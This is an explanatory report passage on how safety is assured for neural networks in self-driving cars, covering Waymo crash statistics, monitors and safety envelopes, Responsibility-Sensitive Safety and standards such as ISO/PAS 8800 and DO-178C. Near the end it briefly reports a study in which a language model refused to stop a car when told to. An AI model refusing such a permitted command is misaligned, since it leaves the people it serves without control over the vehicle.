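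UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios. HUGSIM also does not account for the direction of traffic, so a planner can swerve into the oncoming lane without losing points for it.

The experiment is more useful for finding faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best programmed planner completed the route with the same perception modules, so Look could attribute the crash to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the cause could be in perception or planning. This comparison needs a boundary between the two, which an end-to-end system lacks.

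### Networks on public roads

Some carmakers have removed that boundary. Tesla wrote in its early 2024 release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software that one end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets. The notes did not include crash rates for the old code or the new network, so they do not show whether the change made the cars safer.

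To measure that, a company would have to run both versions in the same kind of car on the same roads. A comparison between companies would mix the effect of the software with the effects of other differences, such as their sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough for full autonomy, while Tesla relies on cameras.

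Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, publishes the most detailed crash data. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These are its crash rates per million miles, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
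| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo compares its cars with all human-driven passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. The figures also do not adjust for the time of day, and the cities get hardly any snow.

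Police records miss many injuries in human drivers' crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by assuming that 32 per cent go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74 per cent lower. The correction does not affect the most serious category, in which human drivers would have had about 58 crashes over the same distance and Waymo had about three. A count of three would be unlikely if the true average were above nine. Waymo's count may be missing some cases, since Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

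An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million Waymo miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024 and counted crashes that drivers would have to report to the police. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own data for Austin, which run to June 2026, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The two Austin results cover different types of crash and different periods, so both may be right. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are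 Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. One had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States for the second time that year and said there had been no injuries or collisions. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

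None of this contradicts the crash data, which cover ordinary streets and count only crashes. A car that drives into a closed road without hitting anybody does not add to the crash rate, but it violates a requirement that any safety case for a driverless car would contain. The average also combines very different results for different types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

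The data also do not show which part of the system is responsible for the result. They measure the combined performance of sensors, trained models, ordinary code and the remote staff whom a car can contact for help. An assessor cannot tell from 93 per cent fewer pedestrian injuries whether the pedestrian detector meets its requirement, because low speeds might compensate for a poor detector, or a poor planner might mask a good one.

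### How many miles without a fatal crash?

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. The distance needed is easy to estimate. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of *p* per mile, the probability of having none in *n* miles is about e^(−*np*). To support the claim that the true rate is below *p* with 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be no more than 5 per cent:

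e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A round figure for human drivers is one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the US rate of road deaths per mile in recent years. The last column is calculated for a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week.

| Rate to support | Miles needed with no fatal crash | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
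| 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million | 60 weeks |
| 1 per 500 million miles | 1.5 billion | Almost 6 years |
| 1 per billion miles | 3 billion | Over 11 years |

A single fatal crash raises the first requirement from 300 million to about 474 million miles, even if another driver caused it. The human rate also has to be measured the same way as the fleet's. In Waymo's example, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts every crash involving one of its cars, so it should compare its rate with the crashed-vehicle rate. Using the crash rate would make its cars look worse than they are.

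The calculation assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful if the software changes. Suppose the fleet gets a retrained network every eight weeks. Each version then drives 40 million miles, and driving that far without a fatal crash supports only the claim that its rate is below 7.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, several times the human rate. A programmed planner changes too, but its developers can often reuse the evidence unaffected by an edit.

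Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, and defends this by saying that studies of earlier safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, grouped different versions and manufacturers. It approves each new release through a separate process before the cars use it, and treats the crash record as a check on that process. This is reasonable, because if dozens of releases pass the same approval and the crash rate stays low, the next one will probably be safe too, at least on similar roads. The freeway closures illustrate why that last condition matters, since Waymo had driven far fewer miles on freeways than on city streets.

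## How can conventional software limit the harm a neural network can do?

If a car maker needs a neural network but cannot show that it is safe enough, a small conventional program can limit what the network does. Salay and Czarnecki offer such designs as an alternative for teams that cannot develop a trained component with the rigour its ASIL requires, or cannot afford to. The program implements the safety requirement in code that reviewers can read, and the network provides the performance.

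### Four designs

The designs differ in when the program takes over:

```
Safety envelope         if the program finds an obstacle:    brake
                        else:                                follow the network's plan

Simplex                 if the network is unsure:            use a cautious rule
                        else:                                use the network's answer

Run-time verification   if the answer breaks a known rule:   go to a safe state
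                        else:                                use the network's answer

Gated classifier        if a known rule settles the case:    use the rule
                        else:                                use the network's answer
```

In a safety envelope, the program and the network run together, but only the program performs the safety function. The program might detect obstacles of any kind, while the network identifies pedestrians so that the car can give them more room. The network can make the car more cautious than the program requires, but never less. The design is possible only if engineers can replace the safety requirement with a stricter one that they can specify completely. Salay and Czarnecki describe the design's aim as a guarantee of safety with a "zero error rate", which is too optimistic, because the program can also be wrong. If a dark car reflects too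 little of the lidar's light, the program will not detect it, and the safety case cannot assume that the network will.

The simplex architecture comes from control engineering, and Aniculaesei et al. (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, credit Sha with introducing it. A complex controller runs the system until a supervising program hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. In the version for classifiers, the program switches to a cautious classifier when the network's confidence is low, so the team needs a cautious classifier it can verify and a trustworthy measure of confidence. The design does not catch mistakes the network makes with high confidence. Salay and Czarnecki warn that one common measure of confidence becomes less reliable for rare inputs, where reliability matters most in a car.

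Run-time verification applies a partial specification while the car is driving. A monitor, developed to a high ASIL, checks whether the input meets the precondition and whether the output breaks a rule. It does not catch wrong outputs that break no rule. If either check fails, the monitor switches the function off and brings the car to a safe state, which requires that such a state exists.

A gated classifier applies the same kind of rule before the network runs, and passes the network only the inputs that the rule cannot classify. It suits a component whose whole output matters for safety, where engineers cannot split off a safety function and program it separately. The gate does not catch the network's mistakes on the inputs it passes on, and the network cannot correct the rule's mistakes because it never receives those inputs. For example, a rule that nothing 8 feet tall or more is a pedestrian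 would wrongly exclude the performer on stilts.

The height rule is also of limited use in a gated classifier or a run-time monitor, because it can only reject the answer "pedestrian" for something too tall. It cannot catch a missed pedestrian, which is the more dangerous error. Catching one requires a condition that identifies people, and any such condition is subject to the grounding problem.

### The 8-foot rule in numbers

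The simplex design applies the height rule in reverse. When the detector is unsure, the car treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki's example is a detector that reports a pedestrian with low confidence, but their general description covers any low-confidence answer. The rule prevents missed pedestrians only when the low-confidence answer is "not a pedestrian".

The following numbers are invented. A lidar program has found 10,000 objects and measured their heights. Of these, 1,000 are pedestrians, all under 8 feet. Another 6,000 are other things under 8 feet, such as litter bins and dogs, and 3,000 are taller, such as lamp posts and lorries. The network gives these answers:

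| | Sure it is a pedestrian | Unsure, probably a pedestrian | Unsure, probably not | Sure it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pedestrians | 940 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| 9,000 other objects | 20 | 100 | 300 | 8,580 |

Of the 400 other objects that leave the network unsure, 240 are under 8 feet. The car's errors then depend on how it handles doubt:

| Policy | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
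| Always accept the network's best guess | 35 | 120 |
| Apply the 8-foot rule when the network is unsure | 10 | 260 |
| Treat every unsure case as a pedestrian | 10 | 420 |
| Apply the 8-foot rule to every object | 0 | 6,000 |

With the rule, the car misses 25 fewer pedestrians but has 140 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if a false alarm only makes the car plan a wider path around a bin, but not if every false alarm triggers an emergency stop. Treating all the unsure cases as pedestrians would add 160 false alarms, all from tall objects, without detecting any more pedestrians.

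The 10 remaining misses are people the network confidently mistook for something else. Developers could require more confidence before accepting its answer, which would move some of the 10 into the unsure group, along with many more bins.

The calculation is also valid only if the heights are right. If someone leans against a lamp post, the lidar program may merge the two into one object 6 metres tall. The rule then classifies that object as definitely not a pedestrian, even though the network's output was uncertain.

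### Several detectors and a vote

A second detector may catch a mistake that the first one made with confidence. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW developed a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams, includes an example with illustrative numbers. A camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them find one. In 1,000 encounters, they miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Since a clean record over 1,000 encounters does not prove that a sensor never fails, the estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is:

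*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

That is about 1 in 91,000. To support the same figure by testing only the complete braking system, a maker would need about 100,000 encounters without a miss. Assuming independence therefore makes the test 100 times shorter.

Suppose instead that all three sensors miss the pedestrian in 1 encounter in 2,000, perhaps because a parked van hides the person until the last moment. Each sensor's overall miss rate stays the same, and its other misses are independent. The vote now fails with a probability of about 0.0005 + 0.000006, or roughly 1 in 2,000. That is 46 times the earlier figure, and voting now only halves the miss rate of the best single sensor. The test could easily fail to reveal the problem, because 1,000 encounters would include no such case about 61 per cent of the time. The BMW framework presents independence only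 as an assumption for a first analysis.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, allow for two sub-systems failing together up to *c* times as often as they would if they were independent. If each sub-system misses a danger with probability at most *p*, and reports an imaginary one with probability at most *p*, a majority vote of three makes either error with probability at most 6*cp*².

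Their target is one such error in a billion hours. With *c* = 1, each sub-system may miss a danger about once in 77,000 hours, so developers need roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. With *c* = 100, each sub-system has to be ten times as reliable, and developers need ten times as much recorded driving. But they cannot determine *c* from the recordings. A sub-system that misses a danger once in 77,000 hours will miss only one or two in 100,000 hours, which is too few to tell whether its misses tend to coincide with those of another.

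The evidence for independence therefore has to come from knowledge of the sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that metal objects can mislead a radar but are unlikely to mislead a camera, while bad weather affects the camera but not the radar. In fog and snow, a camera tends to miss objects, whereas particles in the air reflect a lidar's light and may cause it to report objects that do not exist.

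This argument is reasonable for three kinds of sensor, though it comes without measurements. It does not apply to several networks that process the same camera image. Salay and Czarnecki suggest, as an example of redundancy, training different types of model on the same data and letting them vote. If nobody in that data uses a wheelchair, all the models may miss the same wheelchair user. Developers can also vary the training data, which addresses this problem more directly.

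### A formal rule for safe distance

Once the sensors have found the other vehicles, engineers can specify much of what the car should do about them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call their specification Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules into formulas, starting with "Do not hit someone from behind". For two cars driving in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is:

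```
gap = v1*t + a*t²/2 + (v1 + a*t)²/(2*b1) - v2²/(2*b2)
```

Here *v1* is the speed of the car behind and *v2* the speed of the car in front. The car behind needs *t* seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, then brakes at *b1* or more. The car in front brakes at *b2* or less. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. This is the formula from `brake_decision`, except that it also allows for acceleration during the response time and subtracts the distance the car in front covers while stopping.

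For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, with *t* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b1* = 5 and *b2* = 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres. If the car in front might brake at 10 metres per second squared, the gap grows to 34.35 metres. If it might stop instantly, the gap is 54.35 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this assumption would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the parameters, because each one is a judgement about what drivers may reasonably expect of each other.

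When the gap becomes too small, the car behind has *t* seconds to respond and must then brake by at least *b1* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than *b2*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm that no such collisions occur, and derives Python code that the proof also covers.

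Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can serve as a safety envelope because it doesn't depend on how the planner works. A program calculates a limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby vehicle and applies the strictest one to whatever path the network proposes. Reviewers can read and question every number in the program.

The proof holds only if its assumptions do. A car that runs into a stationary lorry stops far more abruptly than its brakes would allow, so the car behind may hit it despite having kept the gap. The proof also assumes that the positions and speeds are correct, and in practice those often come from a neural network.

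RSS is also limited because it is meant to stop the car from causing collisions, which is a narrower aim than preventing injuries. When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, a car with a green light may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car has still obeyed the RSS rules. A hazard analysis under ISO 26262 considers harm regardless of who is to blame, so an assessor might still want the car to slow down.

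### Conventional software beside a learned driver

Some companies now sell neural networks and conventional software together. In January 2026, NVIDIA, which supplies chips and software to carmakers, announced that its DRIVE AV software uses an end-to-end network for "core driving" alongside a "parallel classical safety stack." A stack is the set of programs that takes a car from sensing to control. The Mercedes-Benz CLA was to be the first car with the software, and its driver still has to supervise. In June, NVIDIA described a similar layer of rule-based functions for driverless taxis, including automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. According to NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the company also pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks.

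These announcements show that the industry takes the idea seriously, but they do not include figures for how often the conventional stack intervenes or how many of the network's errors it misses. NVIDIA also reports that the underlying operating system complies with ISO 26262 at ASIL D, which is evidence that a fault in one program will not spread to another, but not that the braking rules are correct.

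Using two stacks allows most of the rigour to go into the smaller one. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes a design in which the normal driving path needs only ordinary quality management, while a reduced safety path, without comfort functions, has to reach ASIL D. However, the safety path includes its own simplified perception, so the hardest part of the problem remains.

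*SafetyNet* (2021) describes a fallback layer that replaced a learned planner's path if, for example, the path left the drivable surface or would have hit another road user. In simulation, this reduced collisions by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent. But the car also drove more conservatively, and passive behaviour increased by 29.5 per cent.

Someone also has to specify when the safety software takes control. According to *Savvy* (2024), this decision is complex to implement in a simplex architecture because safety and performance conflict. The simpler planner may inherit a situation it cannot resolve if the safety software intervenes late, but the car seldom benefits from the network if it intervenes early. NVIDIA's software apparently has a component for this decision. Constellation Research, reporting on a January 2026 speech by chief executive Jensen Huang, lists a "policy and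 safety evaluator" among the software's parts.

### When the monitor has to recognise a pedestrian

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) measured how many of a pedestrian detector's errors a run-time monitor catches. Their rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of camera frames. They ran the detector in a driving simulator on 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.

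In the difficult scenarios, the detector failed the requirement in 31 runs while giving no sign of a problem, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one run, glare from a low sun saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and a pedestrian vanished from the detector's output for 12 frames. The monitor had tracked that pedestrian at close range and raised an alarm, because its rule is that a tracked person cannot suddenly disappear. Unlike the height rule, this rule can catch a missed pedestrian, but only if the detector found the person earlier.

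The monitor gave no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios. But there were only 100 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent, far too high for a car that makes an emergency stop at every alarm.

In both runs that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a further rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. The rule is easy to check in a simulator, because the software that draws the scene has a list of the real pedestrians. A car on the road has no such list and would need another pedestrian detector to apply the rule.

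The main objection to monitors is that a monitor that has to recognise what the network recognises also lacks a complete specification, for the same reason as the network. If engineers could build a reliable monitor of this kind, they could use it instead of the network. A second model of the surroundings helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. *The Safety Shell* (2023) notes that designs with a separate safety model can detect a fault in the main model only if the same fault does not occur in both at once.

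The best approach is to give the monitor an easier task, with simpler sensing. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a fallback for cars that contains no trained model. It groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and compares their shapes with fixed size limits, so that a rectangle counts as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian. It may well mistake a bollard for a pedestrian, but that does not matter if the car must avoid both.

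The design's weak point is its switch, an anomaly monitor that activates the fallback when the scene contains objects unlike those in the training data. If the monitor fails to detect such an object, the fallback does not take over. In a safety envelope, the lidar program could brake whether or not a monitor had detected an anomaly.

Some checks don't require complex perception of the road. In a lane-keeping system, the worst hazard is a steering movement so violent that no driver could correct it. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, engineers can prevent this at ASIL D by limiting the steering force. The car may still drift gently out of its lane, but the driver can correct that. The method is no longer enough once drivers are allowed to look away, because gentle errors become dangerous too.

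More conservative rules, such as the 8-foot rule, can compensate for crude sensing, but they cause more false alarms. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count both false alarms and missed dangers as safety errors.

The consequences of a false alarm depend on the safe state. Yang and Wang list several possibilities, including a controlled emergency stop, driving more slowly with a larger gap, and switching to a simple backup controller. BMW's system operates at up to 60 km/h. With the braking figures from `brake_decision`, a car at that speed can stop in about 26 metres, compared with about 100 metres at 130 km/h. Drivers in a traffic jam also expect the car ahead to stop. Stopping is less safe for some other products. An infusion pump can stop and sound an alarm, but some patients cannot go without the drug for long. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to be a complete controller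 that can fly it to a landing.

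## What do standards accept in place of a readable unit?

Even when a conventional program limits what a neural network can do, safety usually still depends partly on the network, so the assessor needs evidence about the network too. Reading the weights doesn't provide this evidence. Newer standards instead accept evidence about the data, the training and the test results, together with an argument that connects this evidence to the hazards. Salay and Czarnecki worked out an early version of this approach for cars in their 2018 report.

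### Requirements for data and training

ISO 26262 requires a specification for every software function whose failure could be dangerous. For an ML component, Salay and Czarnecki would accept the strongest partial specification developers can write, plus a set of requirements for the data. The data must cover the inputs the component will receive and include more examples of the riskier ones, so that the error rate is lowest where errors do the most harm.

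Developers can write such requirements with methods that testers already use for code. Suppose a team describes pictures of pedestrians by four kinds of weather, three light levels, three kinds of clothing, four distances and three degrees of concealment. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 432 combinations. At 100 pictures each, the team needs 43,200 pictures, and it might ask for 1,000 of a half-hidden person in dark clothes at night. An assessor can count the pictures in each group, so this is one of the few requirements for a network that can be checked exactly. But the count covers only what the team listed, so if nobody thought of wheelchairs, the data can meet every requirement without showing a wheelchair user.

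The report adds further requirements for the later stages of the work:

| Requirement | What developers must do |
|---|---|
| MLDS1 to MLDS3 | Collect the data, check them against the data requirements, and estimate their uncertainty |
| MLFS1 | Show that every feature the model uses has a causal link to the answer |
| MLTR1 and MLTR2 | Analyse whether the training is adequate, and build the partial specification into it where possible |
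| MLVT1 and MLVT2 | Decide how to divide the data into training, validation and test sets, and validate the model |
| MLTE1 | Check why the model passed or failed a test |

The training analysis covers differences between training and operation (such as a camera mounted at another angle), slow changes in the surroundings, overfitting (in which a model learns accidental details of its examples), and how heavily the training penalises dangerous mistakes. If the penalty for missing a pedestrian is ten times the penalty for a false alarm, the best policy is to report a pedestrian whenever 10 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that one is there. The threshold is then about 9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under equal penalties. The 10 is a safety decision that a reviewer can question, like the 8 in `brake_decision`.

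The requirement about causal links is harder to meet. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, the average pixel value of a picture may happen to correlate with pedestrians in one data set, but it is not an acceptable reason to report a pedestrian. They suggest using LIME, a tool that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an answer, and asking an expert whether those parts were relevant. MLTE1 also calls for a tool of this kind. Two of the substitutes for a readable unit therefore still require developers to interpret part of the network's behavior, using explanations that can be plausible but wrong.

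Several of these requirements also don't define what counts as passing. The report ties the acceptable error rate to the ASIL but gives no figures, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same training analysis passes.

### Where ISO/PAS 8800 draws the line

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", needs less agreement than a full standard. Car makers use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside ISO 26262 and, for systems with complex sensors, ISO 21448.

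*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains which parts of a vehicle each standard covers. The AI model is the trained network with its weights. The AI system is the larger element that contains the model and may include programs that prepare the input or process the output. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system as a whole and to the model. ISO 26262 still applies to the rest of the vehicle and to the conventional programs inside the AI system. So if a network measures the distance to an obstacle and `brake_decision` uses the result, reviewers still read `brake_decision` line by line.

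Engineers derive the model's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, manage the data through its own lifecycle, test the model, analyse its errors and write an assurance argument. The tests that Skoglund and colleagues list include statistical tests with a stated confidence interval, tests with noisy inputs, and searches that use the network's gradient to find errors. If the model cannot meet a requirement, engineers may change the requirement or the vehicle, for instance by restricting where the function works or adding another sensor. This is realistic, but an assessor has to make sure that the team didn't simply relax the requirement until the network passed.

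### A battery gauge as a worked example

The software in an electric car estimates the battery's state of charge, the percentage of its capacity that remains. An estimate that is too low is dangerous during charging, because the charger may continue after the battery is full. The battery can then overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, in which heat causes reactions that release more heat. Conventional programs estimate the charge by counting the current that flows in and out and by comparing the resting voltage with a known curve. Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, studied a neural network that makes the same estimate from 300 successive measurements of voltage, current and temperature.

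Their design places a conventional monitor beside the network. The monitor uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to thermal runaway, and its developers can follow ISO 26262. The researchers took the typical sensor faults from that standard (values out of range, a constant offset, a value that stops changing, and oscillation) and decided which the monitor could handle. The network had to handle the rest, such as an estimate frozen at 60 per cent, which is plausible at any one moment. For these faults, the maker needs evidence under ISO/PAS 8800, including evidence that the training data represent the battery and will remain valid in later use.

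To show what such evidence looks like, they corrupted the network's inputs. A computer stores each measurement as 64 bits, and they forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1 throughout a discharge. The inputs are scaled to between 0 and 1. If bit 12 is stuck at 1, an input of 0.8 becomes 1.6. If bit 11 is stuck at 1, 0.8 doesn't change, but 0.4 becomes 1.6. With bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, the estimates therefore went badly wrong only once the charge fell below about 44 per cent, where the scaled voltage dropped below 0.5.

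Voltage faults disturbed the estimates most, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. Yet among faults that held a bit at 0, temperature faults changed the input data most and the estimates least. Nobody could have predicted this from the inputs alone, because the network weights them in a way people cannot read.

The case study is better as a demonstration of the method than as evidence for this estimator. Both of its error measures ignore sign, so they do not distinguish dangerous underestimates from overestimates. The network learned only from discharge cycles, although the hazard arises during charging. The researchers also left evaluation of the monitor to future work, even though the safety argument depends heavily on it. One line of conventional code could catch an input of 1.6, which is outside the permitted range, but it would miss a fault that changes the input to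 almost zero.

### Gaps in the automotive rules

A carmaker can apply ISO/PAS 8800 to too little of the car. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that a perception model classifies as suitable. Under ISO 26262, they assigned accidental activation no ASIL because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they found that the same event could cause severe injuries. A carmaker that reserved its AI safety work for components with an ASIL would have left this model out.

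The rules also fit poorly when another company trained the model. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested a program that uses a general-purpose language model to turn spoken commands into driving instructions. A car maker that buys such a model cannot inspect its training data or set requirements for it. The researchers tried four models on 30 commands. Some answers took less than 0.1 seconds and others many seconds. At 20 metres per second, a three-second delay adds 60 metres to the 35 that `brake_decision` allows for stopping. One model refused to stop the car when told to. ISO/PAS 8800 has a few short sections on whether an AI system's behaviour matches human intentions, but Feakins and colleagues could not complete a safety argument from them.

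Revision has begun. ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination New work items* (2026) lists proposals from February 2026 for a new Part 1 of ISO/PAS 8800, on definitions, and a Part 2, on general requirements. Experts from China and the United States are also leading work on a separate international standard that is meant to turn general principles into measurable limits. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) quotes the researcher Li Bo, who wants at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours, divided among the AI subsystems. A numerical limit would help assessors. However, for a function in continuous use, even SIL 1, the lowest level of IEC 61508, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Li's limit is ten times as lenient, unless most of the incidents it counts are harmless.

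### A complete safety case

Some documents centre on the safety case. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires one and lists the topics it must address, but lets the maker choose the technology and evidence. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares nine standards, guidance documents and laws by whether they address five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, heavy computing needs, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. It credits only UL 4600 with addressing all five, and ISO 26262 with addressing none. The comparison records whether a document addresses a weakness, not whether it provides a test that an assessor could apply.

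AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a method for building the safety case of an ML component. Its stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each stage produces part of the argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) states that producing the evidence takes a lot of mostly manual work and that AMLAS gives little guidance on models that change after deployment.

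Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, propose a template that also covers end-to-end systems. It divides the argument by development phase and then by factors such as people, methods and measurements. Each claim is listed with possible objections, which developers must answer or accept as remaining risks. These divisions make the argument easier to review even though the software itself has no separate parts, but they do not help anyone trace a crash to a part of the network.

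Markus Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to build a safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. They published the whole safety case with the software and described both in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2023). A radar detects an object, and a neural network determines whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A further check rejects images that differ too much from the training data, so that the car does not brake for unfamiliar objects that the network might mistake for a person.

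The system may operate only on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a speed of up to 70 km/h. Among other requirements, the network must find at least 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres and process ten pictures a second. With the braking figures from `brake_decision`, a car at 70 km/h needs about 33 metres to stop, so a pedestrian visible from 80 metres appears in about 24 pictures before the car has to brake. If misses were independent, a network that misses 7 per cent of pedestrians would miss the same one in five pictures in a row about once in 600,000 attempts. But whatever hides a pedestrian in one picture usually hides them in the next, so Borg and colleagues also set a requirement for sequences of pictures.

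They concluded that the network was safe within these conditions. The result shows that a team can complete every step of such an argument for an unreadable network. It provides no evidence about real roads, and the 93 per cent is a judgement about what is good enough, which another assessor might reject.

### The classes of TR 5469

For industry in general, TR 5469 sorts uses of AI in two ways. The usage level describes what the AI can affect:

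| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A network that measures distances for a robot's emergency stop |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system but cannot make such decisions | A model that reports a worn sensor |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can decide automatically | A language model that writes braking code |
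| B2 | Helps to develop a function that cannot | A language model that writes code for a fault display |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A driving model whose mistakes trigger a separate emergency brake |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because the design keeps them apart | A voice assistant |

The technology class describes how well the available methods work. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. In Class II, they cover part of what is needed, and developers can identify other methods for the rest. In Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods, and TR 5469 offers no way to use such technology except at level D. One component can belong to several classes. For example, the code libraries that run a network are in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

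TR 5469's classification scheme is sensible, but it has no objective test for separating Class II from Class III, and that boundary determines whether a maker may use a neural network at all. A maker with a product to sell will argue for Class II. For a robot's emergency stop, the assessor would have to judge whether extra tests and data checks make up for the missing code review.

TR 5469 only provides information, but its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. TS 22440 began as a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*. On 6 May 2024, ISO and IEC deleted that project and registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which now holds the requirements. According to the German standards body DIN, developers are to use it together with the existing safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508.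 The worked examples are in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

### Aircraft software

DO-178C grades aircraft software by the worst effect of a failure: catastrophic at Level A, hazardous at B, major at C and minor at D. (Level E software has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet.) Level A has 71 objectives, B has 69, C has 62 and D has only 26. Most of those that disappear between C and D concern the detailed design and the code:

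| Objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write high-level requirements and test the software against them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write low-level requirements, and source code that follows them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review the source code against the low-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test the software against the low-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
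| Reach full statement coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reach full decision coverage | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reach full modified condition/decision coverage | Yes | No | No | No |

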